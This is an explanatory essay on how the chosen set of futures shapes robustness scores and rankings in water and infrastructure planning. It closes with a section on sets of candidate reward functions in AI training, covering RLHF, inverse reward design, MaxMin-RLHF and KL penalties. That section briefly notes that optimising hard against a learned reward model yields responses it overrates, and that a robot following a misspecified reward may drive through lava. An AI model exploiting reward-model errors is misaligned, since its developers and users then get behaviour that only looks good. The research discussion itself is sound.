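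But the cutoff still comes from counting futures. The next table is an invented example of the 90% rule. The fourth column gives the plan's success rate among the futures in that row and the wetter rows above it. The last column gives the same rate after the analyst adds 120 very wet futures in which the plan succeeds.

| Driest ten-year average | Futures | Successes | Success rate, this row and wetter | After adding 120 wet futures |
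|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |
| 12.5 to 13 | 20 | 18 | 97% | 99% |
| 12 to 12.5 | 20 | 14 | 90% | 96% |
| 11.5 to 12 | 20 | 6 | 78% | 90% |
| Below 11.5 | 20 | 0 | 65% | 83% |

The 90% rule puts the cutoff at 12 in the original set and at 11.5 in the larger one, although the plan and the river are the same. The wet futures raise the overall success rate among futures above the cutoff, so the rule can allow more failures at the dry end.

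Adding wet futures doesn't change the success rate within each of the drier rows. The plan still succeeds in only 6 of the 20 futures between 11.5 and 12. An analyst who reports these rates along with the cutoff gives readers a result that doesn't depend on how many wet futures were added.

The rule also means that roughly one in ten futures above the agency's cutoff still failed, so a drought slightly milder than 11.9 million is not necessarily safe. The rule does not determine the failure rate below the cutoff, and readers need that rate to judge how likely "probably" is.

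### What the search cannot find

A search can link failures only to quantities that vary across the tested futures. If the planner in the first example had tested every flow only at a demand of 5.0, "flow 11 or less" would have described the failures with 100% coverage and density. The description would have looked better only because the set no longer included the exceptions to it.

The agency's main analysis used one schedule for demand in the upstream states, rising from 5.46 million acre-feet in 2027 to 5.99 million in 2060. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) repeated the search with five other schedules, including constant demands from 4.5 to 6 million. Lower demand generally left more water in Lake Powell, but the effect was smaller in dry conditions, when upstream users cannot get all the water they want anyway. The agency notes that the Supply Driven plan does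 not follow this pattern, so lower demand might not reduce its 11.9 million cutoff.

The flow statistics also leave out how full the lake is at the start. The draft tried three starting levels, but its cutoff doesn't distinguish between them. *Lake Powell faces low-elevation operations in 2027* (Western Water, 2026) reported that the Interior Department cut the 2026 release from 7.48 to 6 million acre-feet after projections showed the lake falling below 3,500 feet. A future that starts near this level could fail in its first year, however wet the following decade is.

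A search can locate the boundary more precisely when more futures lie near it. In the first example, a planner who looks only at a demand of 5.0 knows that the plan fails at a flow of 11 and succeeds at 12, but not where between them it starts to succeed. The agency wrote its own version of PRIM to test the value from each of its 1,200 futures as a possible cutoff. But those futures share 400 flow sequences, so each statistic has at most 400 different values. The agency had also chosen half of the sequences because they differed from those it already had, which spreads them out instead of concentrating them near one plan's boundary.

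This matters because 11.9 and 11.8 differ by less than 1%. It would be rash to conclude from that margin alone that a repeat of the worst drought on record falls on the wrong side of the cutoff. The agency's later estimate of about 11.5 million for 2017 to 2026 makes the conclusion more secure, because it would hold even if the cutoff were several tenths of a million too high.

Bonham recommends spreading the simulations evenly across the ranges of the uncertain quantities. A grid of eight flows and eight demands takes 64 simulations but tests only eight different flows, whereas 64 well-scattered simulations can test 64 different flows. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) suggests choosing new simulations in batches, in the regions where more data would help most. Planners could use this method to check a cutoff so close to the historical record with few extra simulations.

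Correlations in the set can mislead a search even when the boundary is well sampled. If every hot decade is also dry, heat and low rainfall predict the failures equally well, and the algorithm cannot identify which one empties the reservoir. The set would need a hot, wet decade or a cool, dry one to separate their effects. On the Colorado, a ten-year drought does more damage if it follows other dry years than if it begins with full reservoirs. The 11.9 million cutoff therefore depends on the years surrounding droughts in these 400 sequences, and it could change if the same droughts were surrounded by wetter or drier years.

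*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* points out that supposedly neutral analyses contain hidden assumptions about the ranges of uncertain factors and their independence from one another. Declining to assign probabilities doesn't remove these assumptions. The agency's claim is therefore right about forecasts, but too strong if readers take it to mean that the cutoff doesn't depend on the set.

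### Putting a description to use

Bonham, Kasprzyk and Zagona (2025), in *Taxonomy of purposes, methods, and recommendations for vulnerability analysis*, compare methods by their accuracy, flexibility and interpretability, and argue that the right balance depends on what the description is for. They use "vulnerability analysis" as the name for this kind of search. Bonham's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the review, identifies five purposes:

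- Scoping: analysts find out which uncertainties and policy choices matter enough to study further.
- Creating policies: planners revise a plan to cope with the conditions that defeat it.
- Comparing policies: decision makers ask which plan's failure conditions are more likely.
- Negotiation: the search runs over the policy choices themselves and looks for settings that satisfy several parties.
- Monitoring: planners watch for signs that failure conditions are approaching.

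As an example of the third purpose, suppose existing policy fails if inflow drops below 95% of the historical average, and adding desalination plants lowers that threshold to 90%. The parties then need to discuss how likely an inflow between 90% and 95% is, and whether protection against it is worth the cost of the plants. For monitoring, a plan that fails below 80% might have a trigger at 90%, to leave time to act.

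A complicated description may be fine for scoping, where the readers are analysts, but a public debate about competing plans needs a simple one. Parker and colleagues interviewed experts, who found scenarios from traditional qualitative methods easier to understand and most useful for scoping. They thought scenarios from simulations contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. These findings suggest using both kinds of scenario.

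On the Colorado, people outside the Bureau of Reclamation could run such analyses themselves. In 2023 the agency launched a website where users could design operating rules, set their own performance goals and see when the rules failed. By November 2025 it had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies. The agency credits the site with a major role in shaping the Maximum Operational Flexibility plan, which later did best at keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet. That is better evidence of usefulness than a stated preference, though it comes from the agency that built the tool.

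### Different users, different failures

A lake level of 3,500 feet is the same for everyone, but the severity of a water shortage varies from user to user. In the state of Colorado, the holders of the oldest water rights take their share first, so when the river is low, a farm with a recent right may get nothing while a neighbour with an older one gets a full supply.

The Shoshone Power Plant has a large water right that dates from 1902. When the plant claims its water, upstream users with newer rights must stop diverting water or replace what they take. The plant returns most of the water to the river, where rafters, anglers and others downstream benefit from it. If the plant shuts down for repairs, as it did in 2007 and 2019, nobody has to honour the right. Upstream users may then have more water and downstream users less, so the same shutdown can prevent a failure for one group and cause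 one for the other.

In *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020), Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues therefore ran scenario discovery separately for hundreds of water users in this part of the basin. Their futures varied river flows, evaporation, demand, infrastructure and water rights. They tried many definitions of failure for each user, based on how large a shortage the user would tolerate and how often. Robustness differed greatly between users, and between definitions for the same user. The factors that best explained the failures also changed with the definition.

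*Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) reports from hundreds of thousands of simulated scenarios that the main cause of a water user's mild shortages may not be the main cause of their severe ones. A planner who looks only at severe shortages could therefore monitor the wrong cause for a farmer whose business suffers from frequent mild ones.

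A set can therefore also be good enough for one party and poor for another. Futures close to Lake Powell's failure boundary may be far from a particular farm's failure boundary. High coverage and density for the whole basin would not reveal this.

Nobody can read thousands of descriptions, so analysts have to condense them. In *Scenario storyline discovery for planning in multi-actor human-natural systems confronting change*, Hadjimichael, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort futures by their effects on different users, sectors and parts of the basin, then select a few drought storylines for planning. A presentation of this work, *Scenario storyline discovery for multi-actor human-natural systems confronting change* (2024), describes one drought that greatly increased shortages across the basin but left some districts and users largely unaffected. Whoever selects the storylines has to decide whose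 shortages count, and an average over the basin would hide that decision.

Analysts can postpone part of this choice by recording the size of each shortage instead of pass or fail. Bonham points out that people can then set or change their thresholds after the search, without repeating it. A farmer who learns that a 10% shortage is unavoidable can ask which conditions lead to a 20% shortage, if the set contains futures dry enough to cause it.

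## Evidence on whether the choice of set changes the decision

Adding a long drought to the table of release rules changed the planner's choice, but that table used invented scores. Several research groups have looked for the same effect in larger models by keeping the plans and the model the same, changing the set of futures, and checking whether the plans' scores and ranking change.

### Three hundred sets for one lake

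In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (2020), McPhail, Maier and colleagues used the Lake Problem, a hypothetical case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Cutting pollution costs money, but the lake has a tipping point beyond which its condition worsens sharply. Five quantities are uncertain: the average and variability of natural pollution, the rates at which the lake removes and recycles pollution, and the discount rate, which determines how much future money is worth today.

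They tested 4,611 plans in 18,000 futures, grouped into 300 sets of 20 to 100 futures. They spread the futures in three ways:

- uniform: evenly across the ranges of all five quantities;
- diverse: in clusters around four very different points, much as planners take a few emissions pathways and run several climate models on each;
- targeted: along a line from the best combination of conditions to the worst.

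For each set, they scored every plan with 11 robustness measures, including the worst-case rule, minimax regret and the satisficing score. They did this separately for peak phosphorus, economic benefit and reliability (the share of time that pollution stays below a critical level).

A plan's score often differed by more than 10% between sets. Scores from the clustered sets differed most from the others, because clusters can miss whole levels of performance. Scores for economic benefit, which varies smoothly with conditions, changed less than scores for phosphorus and reliability, which jump at the tipping point. How the futures were spread generally mattered more than their number.

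The ranking of the plans mostly stayed the same, so McPhail and colleagues conclude that different sets would lead to similar decisions in this case. That is reassuring for a planner who only has to pick one plan from a list, but it doesn't help someone who promises that a plan meets its goal in 80% of futures, because that promise depends on the plan's score rather than its rank.

### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau-b

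McPhail and colleagues used Kendall's tau-b to measure how well two rankings agree, based on every pair of plans. A pair is concordant if the same plan ranks higher under both sets of futures, and discordant if the order reverses. A pair that ties under either set is neither.

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here *C* and *D* are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, *N* is the total number of pairs, and *T₁* and *T₂* are the numbers of pairs that tie in the first and second set. A value of 1 means the plans rank in the same order under both sets, and −1 means the order is reversed. The table gives invented scores for four plans.

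| Plan | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| K | 80 | 50 | 60 |
| L | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| M | 60 | 40 | 30 |

The four plans form six pairs, with no ties. The rankings under sets 1 and 2 differ only in the order of L and M, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Every score is at least 20 points lower in set 2, but J is still the best plan. The rankings under sets 1 and 3 differ only in the order of J and K, so tau-b is again 0.67, but the planner would choose K instead of J.

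Tau-b doesn't show whether a disagreement affects the top of the list. With 4,611 plans there are about 10.6 million pairs, so if the best plan dropped to hundredth place and the others kept their order, tau-b would still be above 0.9999. McPhail and colleagues infer from the stable rankings that the same plan would come first, but a high tau-b doesn't establish this. Such a drop may not matter much if the top hundred plans are nearly identical, but a planner with five quite different options should check directly which one comes first.

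Tau-b can also exaggerate a disagreement. Under a rule that judges each plan by its best result, nearly every plan in the lake study reached 100% reliability in some favourable future, so most of them tied. Suppose four plans score 100, 100, 100 and 99 in one set, and 100, 100, 99 and 100 in another. The last two plans are the only pair with different scores in both sets, and their order reverses, so tau-b is −1/3 even though no score changes by more than one point.

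The other exceptions are more substantial. Rankings sometimes changed under measures of how lopsided or peaked a plan's results are, and under a measure that adds up shortfalls below the plan's own median. These measures describe the spread of a plan's results more than their level, and the spread depends heavily on which futures are in the set.

The study's design also favours stable rankings. All 300 sets come from the same ranges, so the study doesn't test how changing those ranges would affect the rankings. Releasing less pollution lowers phosphorus in every future, so a plan that releases less than another every year can't do worse on phosphorus or reliability, whichever futures are chosen. McPhail and colleagues warn that their specific results probably apply only to this case, although other researchers can use the same procedure elsewhere.

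### Four sets for the Upper Colorado

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, by Quinn and colleagues, reached a less comfortable result with a model of hundreds of water users in the Upper Colorado basin. The study compared four sets of futures:

- an even sample of river conditions centred on recent history;
- futures based on climate projections;
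- futures based on reconstructions of the distant past;
- an even sample wide enough to span the other three.

The factors that mattered most changed from set to set, and so did the ranking of users by robustness. According to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages among users could also vary starkly. So the choice of an even sample, in which every combination of conditions counts equally and each factor varies independently, can affect the results. Many planners call this approach "scenario-neutral" because it seems to avoid any judgement about likelihood.

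Changing only a factor's range can change its measured importance. Quinn and colleagues measured importance by the share of variation in results that each factor explains. Suppose a user's shortage equals demand minus supply, and both vary evenly and independently over ranges of the same width. Each then explains half of the variance in shortage. The variance of each grows with the square of its range, so if the analyst doubles the range of supply, supply explains four fifths and demand one fifth. The analyst would now advise planners to monitor supply, although nothing about the river or its users has changed.

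This is compatible with the lake study because McPhail and colleagues ranked plans, whereas Quinn and colleagues ranked water users. A change in the ranking of users can lead planners to help different people or monitor different conditions, but it doesn't show that they would choose different operating rules. The result from Quinn and colleagues is still evidence against the idea that even, independent sampling is neutral. Patrick Reed, one of Quinn's co-authors, writes in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems, and suggests that analysts vary the design of the set itself.

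### Wider bounds

Reis and Shortridge (2020) varied the bounds as well as the spread of the uncertain climate and economic conditions facing a reservoir system in Ethiopia. They ran the same RDM analysis with four probability distributions, and the conditions that best explained failure changed with the distribution (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022, *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*). Two of the distributions extended the ranges, which lowered the robustness scores. Reis and Shortridge recommend sampling evenly from extended ranges.

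Extending the ranges seems to be a good way to find failures, but the score then depends on how far the analyst extends each one. The score may fall only because the added futures are harsher.

An airport study shows that wider bounds can also change which plan performs better. *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) compares two plans for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport over 30 years. The fixed plan opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to smaller airports, whatever happens to demand. The adaptive plan prepares for the same steps but starts building only if traffic passes 450,000 flights a year or changing winds raise the use of the cross-wind runway by more than 10%. It moves flights only when traffic approaches 510,000 a year, and limits traffic if the noisy area grows too much.

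McPhail and colleagues report that in a later version of this study, from 2012, the fixed plan did better when the set covered a narrow range of demand, and the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. This makes sense because, if demand follows the forecast, a runway that is ready on time is valuable and waiting for a trigger only causes delay. The freedom to build nothing, or to limit traffic, is worth more when demand could collapse or soar.

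The range can depend on a choice that looks purely technical, such as which distribution to fit to past data. In the 2010 version, Kwakkel and colleagues drew yearly changes in demand from a lognormal distribution fitted to data from the world's 30 largest airports. A Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme changes much more often, fitted the data slightly better, but they rejected it because it allowed demand to fall by more than 100%, which is impossible. They could instead have capped the falls and kept the other extreme changes, which would have given a wider set and probably helped the adaptive plan.

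### Levees on the Po

Ciullo and colleagues found an easy way to test many assumptions on a real river, the Po in northern Italy. They simulated a severe flood, with a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, and compared three options: leaving the levees as they are, raising them at critical points, and strengthening them at those points. Because nobody knows exactly how high the water must rise before each levee breaks, they ran 4,500 simulations that varied the breaking level evenly between the top of the levee and two metres below it.

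They then asked how the scores would change under 15 other assumptions about levee strength. Instead of running new simulations, they gave each existing one a weight:

wᵢ = probability density of simulation i under the new assumption / its density under the original one.

The new satisficing score is the sum of the weights of the successful simulations, divided by the total number of simulations. A simulation is successful if flood damage stays at or below the level set for the area. The table gives the results for five flood-prone areas, labeled with the study's code names.

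| Area | Best measure with even sampling | Next best | Best under the 15 other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthen, 100% | Raise, 80% | Strengthen in all 15 |
| 2 | Strengthen, 81% | Raise or leave, 75% | Raise in all 15 |
| 3 | Raise, 79% | Leave, 74% | Raise in all 15 |
| 4 | Raise, 76% | Leave, 74% | Raise if levees are weak, leave if strong |
| 5 | Leave, 74% | Raise, 72% | Raise if levees are weak, leave if strong |

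In three of the five areas, the best measure under at least some of the assumptions differs from the best measure under even sampling. Ciullo and colleagues call the result for area 2 surprising. If most of the weight falls on a small share of the simulations, part of a change in the results can be noise, so it is worth running new simulations before acting on the change.

Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures. Reweighting also makes this easier, because an analyst can reduce the weight of those futures later without rerunning the model.

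### How many futures are enough?

Large sets take time to simulate. Bonham mentions a robustness analysis for the Colorado River that took two months of continuous computing, and tested whether smaller sets would be enough. Bonham took 463 operating policies for Lake Mead that had already been simulated in 500 futures, drew smaller sets of 50 to 450 futures, and compared the policy ranking from each with the ranking from all 500. Fewer than 500 futures were enough to rank the policies accurately, and a fraction of the 500 was enough to identify the ten most robust. The number needed depended on the robustness measure.

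The published version, *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (2024), also uses measures of how well a set fills the range of conditions. According to Bonham, these measures predict well whether a smaller set will give an accurate ranking, so planners can check a set before running any simulations.

Planners need fewer futures to rank plans than to score them accurately, because every plan faces the same sample. If a plan succeeds in 75% of all possible futures, its score in a random sample of 50 will typically be off by about 6 percentage points, and in a sample of 500 by about 2. But an unusually dry sample lowers most of the plans' scores together, so their order may not change. Any kind of future missing from Bonham's 500 is also missing from a smaller set drawn from them, so the test shows how many futures planners need from a given source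 but can't show whether that source is the right one.

Planners also use sets to design plans, before ranking them. McPhail and colleagues found all 4,611 lake plans by optimising for a single reference future, then kept that list fixed. In *Solving the robustness puzzle* (2025), Huang, Sangiorgio and colleagues studied the design stage, using a hypothetical dam on Australia's Upper Adelaide River and Lake Como. For each site, they used a set of fairly similar futures from the 2030s and a set of more diverse futures from the 2080s. They also compared two ways of searching for operating rules. One optimises rules for each future separately and then keeps those that are most robust across the set, while the other optimises robustness across the set directly.

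For the dam, the two searches gave nearly the same robustness when the futures were similar. When the futures were diverse, the direct search found rules that were much better at keeping enough water in storage. At Lake Como, the direct search reduced floods and low water but made downstream shortages worse. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a few extreme futures influenced the search and led to costly or risky decisions. So even a stable ranking may omit a plan that a different set of futures would have produced.

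### When a ranking survives a change of set

For the satisficing score, the comparison between two plans *a* and *b* depends only on the futures in which one succeeds and the other fails:

Sat(a, U) − Sat(b, U) = the share of U in which only *a* succeeds − the share in which only *b* succeeds.

As with the Colorado plans, if one plan succeeds in every scenario where another does, it can't rank below the other, whichever uncertainty set is used. Strengthening in area 1 on the Po is an example, because it succeeded in almost every simulation.

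The order of plans is more likely to change with the choice of set when the plans fail in different places. On the Po, a levee that breaks upstream relieves the areas downstream, so a measure that protects one area can flood another. Areas 4 and 5 also had leads of only 2 points. Suppose plan *a* leads by 20 points in futures with weak levees and plan *b* leads by 16 points in futures with strong ones. Then *a* scores higher if less than 20/36, or about 56%, of the set consists of futures with strong levees. Reporting this break-even share would let readers judge whether their own view of the levees changes the choice.

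Thresholds in the system make the bounds more important. A lake plan that allows more pollution earns more money and may look best in every future where the lake stays healthy. The same plan may do very badly under a wider set that includes futures where the lake tips. The three ways of spreading futures in the lake study covered the same ranges, so they were less likely to differ in whether they included any futures where the lake tips.

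Omitting correlations can reverse a ranking even if every range stays the same. Suppose plan *a* fails only in futures that are in both the hotter half and the drier half of the set, and plan *b* fails in the driest 40%, whatever the temperature. If heat and drought vary independently, *a* fails in 25% of futures and *b* in 40%, so *a* ranks first. If the hotter futures are always the drier ones, *a* fails in 50% and *b* still fails in 40%, so *b* ranks first. An analyst who samples heat and drought independently would choose *a* without seeing that the choice depends on that assumption.

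Planners can check whether the choice of set changes the decision by ranking their plans with several different sets. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, recommend choosing the top plan if the rankings are similar. If they aren't, planners have to use judgement or accept that they cannot identify a most robust plan. The check depends on how varied the sets are, because sets that all omit the same dimension can give similar rankings even when including it would change them.

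### From model lakes to real ones

Rankings can hold despite large changes in scores, as in the lake study, or reverse, as in the airport study. A handful of cases is too few to estimate how often rankings reverse in real planning. McPhail and colleagues recommend further work with workshops, case studies of real infrastructure and pilot studies.

Kwakkel and colleagues compare computer experiments to animal trials in medicine, which can justify further testing of a treatment but can't replace trials on patients. They list simulation games with actual decision makers and case studies of successful plans among the stronger forms of evidence, but put a question mark where the equivalent of clinical trials would go.

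Studies of real places also simplify. The Po study counts only damage to residential buildings, and Ciullo and colleagues did not refine their first design of the measures for the whole river. The airport model leaves out costs and assumes that the people running the airport keep to a fixed plan even when it is clearly failing, though in practice they would probably abandon it.

The rules about pairs of plans are more general because they follow from how the scores are calculated. They hold for any table of plans and futures, whether the lake is real or hypothetical. A planner on the Colorado can therefore count the futures in which only one of two plans succeeds, but needs evidence about the river to judge whether those futures resemble the coming decades.

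## Sets of candidate objectives in AI training

The Bureau of Reclamation built its set of futures from measurements, tree rings and climate models. An AI developer can build a set of candidate objectives partly by asking people what they want, but their answers usually fit more than one reward function.

Demonstrations have an obvious gap. A reward function that gives every outcome the same number makes every way of behaving optimal, so nobody can rule it out by showing how to do a task. Comparisons leave a gap too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to the choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

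P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the choices can't show whether a person likes all the responses or dislikes all of them.

Lazzati and Metelli call the reward functions that fit the feedback the feasible set. If R(f) contains the rewards that fit one piece of feedback *f*, then

feasible set = the intersection of R(f) over all the feedback.

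R(f) depends on how the developer assumes people produce feedback. If the developer assumes that a demonstrator behaves perfectly, R(f) contains only the rewards under which the demonstration is optimal. If the developer allows for a shortfall of up to *t*, R(f) also contains rewards under which the demonstration is within *t* of optimal.

### What two comparisons leave open

In this invented example, an assistant's answers have two qualities, accuracy and brevity, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The candidate reward functions are

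r = w × accuracy + (1 − w) × brevity,

where *w* can be anything from 0 to 1. A user makes two choices:

1. The user prefers an answer with accuracy 8 and brevity 2 to one with accuracy 5 and brevity 4. Three points of accuracy are therefore worth at least two of brevity, so 3w ≥ 2(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.4.
2. The user prefers an answer with accuracy 6 and brevity 7 to one with accuracy 7 and brevity 3. Here 4(1 − w) ≥ w, which gives w ≤ 0.8.

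The feasible set is every *w* from 0.4 to 0.8. The developer can choose among three policies. Each policy's regret is highest at one end of the range or the other, so two columns of scores are enough.

| Policy | Accuracy, brevity | Score if w = 0.4 | Score if w = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 9, 1 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| Balanced | 7, 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| Brief | 3, 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

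Minimax regret picks the balanced policy. The user's two answers cut that policy's maximum regret from 4.0 to 1.0, although the developer still doesn't know *w*.

Now suppose the developer assumes that users can't reliably notice differences of less than half a point. The same two choices then allow any *w* from 0.3 to 0.9, and the maximum regret of the balanced policy rises to 1.6. Lazzati and Metelli describe this as a trade-off in which a stricter assumption about people gives a smaller set and a better guarantee, but if the assumption is false, the feasible set may not contain the intended objective.

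The user and the developer both shape this set. The developer also decided that only accuracy and brevity count, so no answer to these questions could show that the user cares about politeness.

### Preparing for the worst remaining reward

Most reward-learning methods, according to Lazzati and Metelli, pick an arbitrary member of the feasible set and proceed as if it were the true reward. They propose to choose the *x* with the smallest worst-case loss instead:

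I = the minimum over x of the maximum over r in the feasible set of L(r, x).

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing *x* if *r* is the true reward. When *x* is a policy, the loss is regret, and the rule is minimax regret. They call *I* the uninformativeness of the feedback. In the example above, *I* is 1.0 if the developer must pick one of the three policies. *I* depends on how the reward will be used as well as on the feedback, so the same answers may be enough for one purpose and far too few for another.

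Lazzati and Metelli illustrate this with a simulated three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it. A simulated person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. From six pieces of feedback, their algorithm had to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. Across the feasible rewards, the difference ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm chose the midpoint, 0.20, which could be wrong by at most 0.82, while a developer who used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Because the range includes zero, the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

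The robust choice can at best halve the worst-case error for losses that behave like distances, but it can reduce worst-case regret by much more. Suppose a developer knows only that a particular policy is optimal. A constant reward is consistent with that information, but it makes every policy optimal, so training on it could produce any policy. Deploying the policy known to be optimal gives zero regret under every reward consistent with that information.

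Sometimes the best reward to train on lies outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with two candidates and three actions.

| Reward function | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Candidate 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A system trained on candidate 1 takes action 1, which loses a full point if candidate 2 is true. Training on candidate 2 risks the same loss if candidate 1 is true. Action 3 never loses more than 0.5, but it isn't the best action under either candidate. Adding every weighted average of the two candidates to the set doesn't help, because with a weight of λ on candidate 1, the three actions score λ, 1 − λ and 0.5, and one of the first two always scores at least 0.5. To make a system reliably choose action 3, the developer has to train it on some other reward, such as one that gives 1 to action 3 and 0 to the rest.

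That makes more sense if the reward is a tool for producing behaviour that is acceptable under every candidate objective than if it is supposed to describe what somebody wants. A developer who searches only among plausible accounts of people's wishes will miss such a reward.

### A written reward as evidence

Sometimes the developer has no comparisons, only a hand-written reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In its example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets about lava and tests the reward on maps without any. A robot that optimizes the written reward literally may then drive straight through lava.

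Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment. If *w* is a possible set of weights on features such as grass and lava, then

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior probability, and φ is the average of the features the robot meets in training when it follows the written reward. Z(w) adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done if *w* were true. β represents trust in the designer, and works roughly like the number of good demonstrations the robot is assumed to have seen.

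The training maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on w·φ. The written reward therefore gives no evidence about that weight, and very negative values remain as likely as they were at the start. The robot samples weights from the resulting distribution and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward over the sample, which avoids lava.

In tests on small grid maps, the robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain. It also avoided lava without these indicators when the designer had fitted the reward to raw sensor readings. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had been trained without examples of lava and could misclassify it as the target.

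The guarantee covers only the sampled weights, much as a planner's worst case covers only the sampled futures. The designer chooses the features, the prior and β. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, requires only a prior and a feasible way to update it, which leaves the hardest choice to the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't work well unless the prior assigns some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot's only data on terrain were red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants.

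The sample contains both positive and negative weights for unfamiliar terrain, but the worst-case rule uses only the negative ones. The robot's caution would therefore also make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold, just as it avoids lava.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot measures rewards relative to action 2, so that action 2 scores zero under every candidate. It will then choose action 2 over action 1 unless every candidate favours action 1. If it measures relative to action 1, the bias reverses. In these tests, the average features from training worked best as the reference point, so when in doubt the robot tried to reproduce the features it would typically have encountered in training. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other cautious rules, such as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the sample.

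### Asking only the questions that matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Regan and Boutilier had already worked out how to choose such questions. They start with upper and lower bounds on the reward for every action in every state, which a user or expert can supply. They then ask whether a particular reward is at least *b*, the midpoint between its bounds, so each answer halves the range for that reward.

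They ask about the state and action with the highest value of

gap × the larger of f and g.

The gap is the difference between the two bounds. *f* measures how often the current minimax-regret policy takes that action in that state, and *g* measures the same for the policy that could outperform it by the most. If neither policy ever takes that action in that state, the reward for it doesn't affect the current maximum regret, however wide the gap.

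They tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, using simulated users who always answered truthfully. On average, fewer than 100 questions brought the maximum regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but proving it optimal took more. By the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total length. A simpler method that always asked about the widest interval reduced the length to 16% but lowered regret more slowly.

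In a larger problem, which involved dividing computing resources between two servers, Regan and Boutilier's regret-based questions covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action before regret was almost zero. Questions chosen with the worst-case rule covered 68%. On the random problems, the regret-based questions even led to better worst-case scores than those chosen with the worst-case rule, except early on.

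As in decision scaling, people need to be precise only where precision could change the decision. The initial bounds can therefore be wide, which makes the choice of set easier to defend. But one wrong answer can permanently remove the intended objective from the set. Regan and Boutilier left the handling of unreliable answers to later work.

### Groups with different preferences

The candidates can also represent people who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that no single reward can represent sufficiently diverse preferences, and fits several reward models instead. In simplified form, it then chooses the policy with the highest value of

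the minimum over groups k of the expected reward under r_k.

The guarantee is that no group's expected reward falls below this minimum. The developer chooses the number of groups, then an algorithm sorts the preference data into them and fits a model to each, so the set depends partly on the data. People whose preferences are lost in their group's average have no model of their own. The tests used GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Tulu2, both small by current standards.

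*MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences using less compute, shows that this rule generalises the older practice of maximising a weighted sum of rewards. The rule uses whichever weights are worst for the policy, rather than weights fixed in advance. *MPO* also finds that, in practice, balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

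The rule also assumes that scores from different groups are comparable, so the gap in the Bradley-Terry model matters here. Suppose policy M gives the majority 9 and the minority 2, while policy N gives them 7 and 6. The rule chooses N. If we add 6 to all the minority's scores, M gives 9 and 8 and N gives 7 and 12, so the rule chooses M. The minority's comparisons fit both versions equally well. Minimax regret picks N either way, because the minority loses 4 points under M and the majority loses only 2 under N. The developer still has to decide whether a point means the same to both groups.

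### Sets around one learned reward

Most developers fit a single reward model, which contains errors. If they optimise hard against it, they tend to get responses that the model overrates. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the language model before this training:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, apply an earlier theorem by which maximising this is the same as maximising the worst-case reward over a set of possible errors. If Δ(y) is the amount by which the reward model overrates response *y*, the set contains all errors for which

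the sum over y of π(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1,

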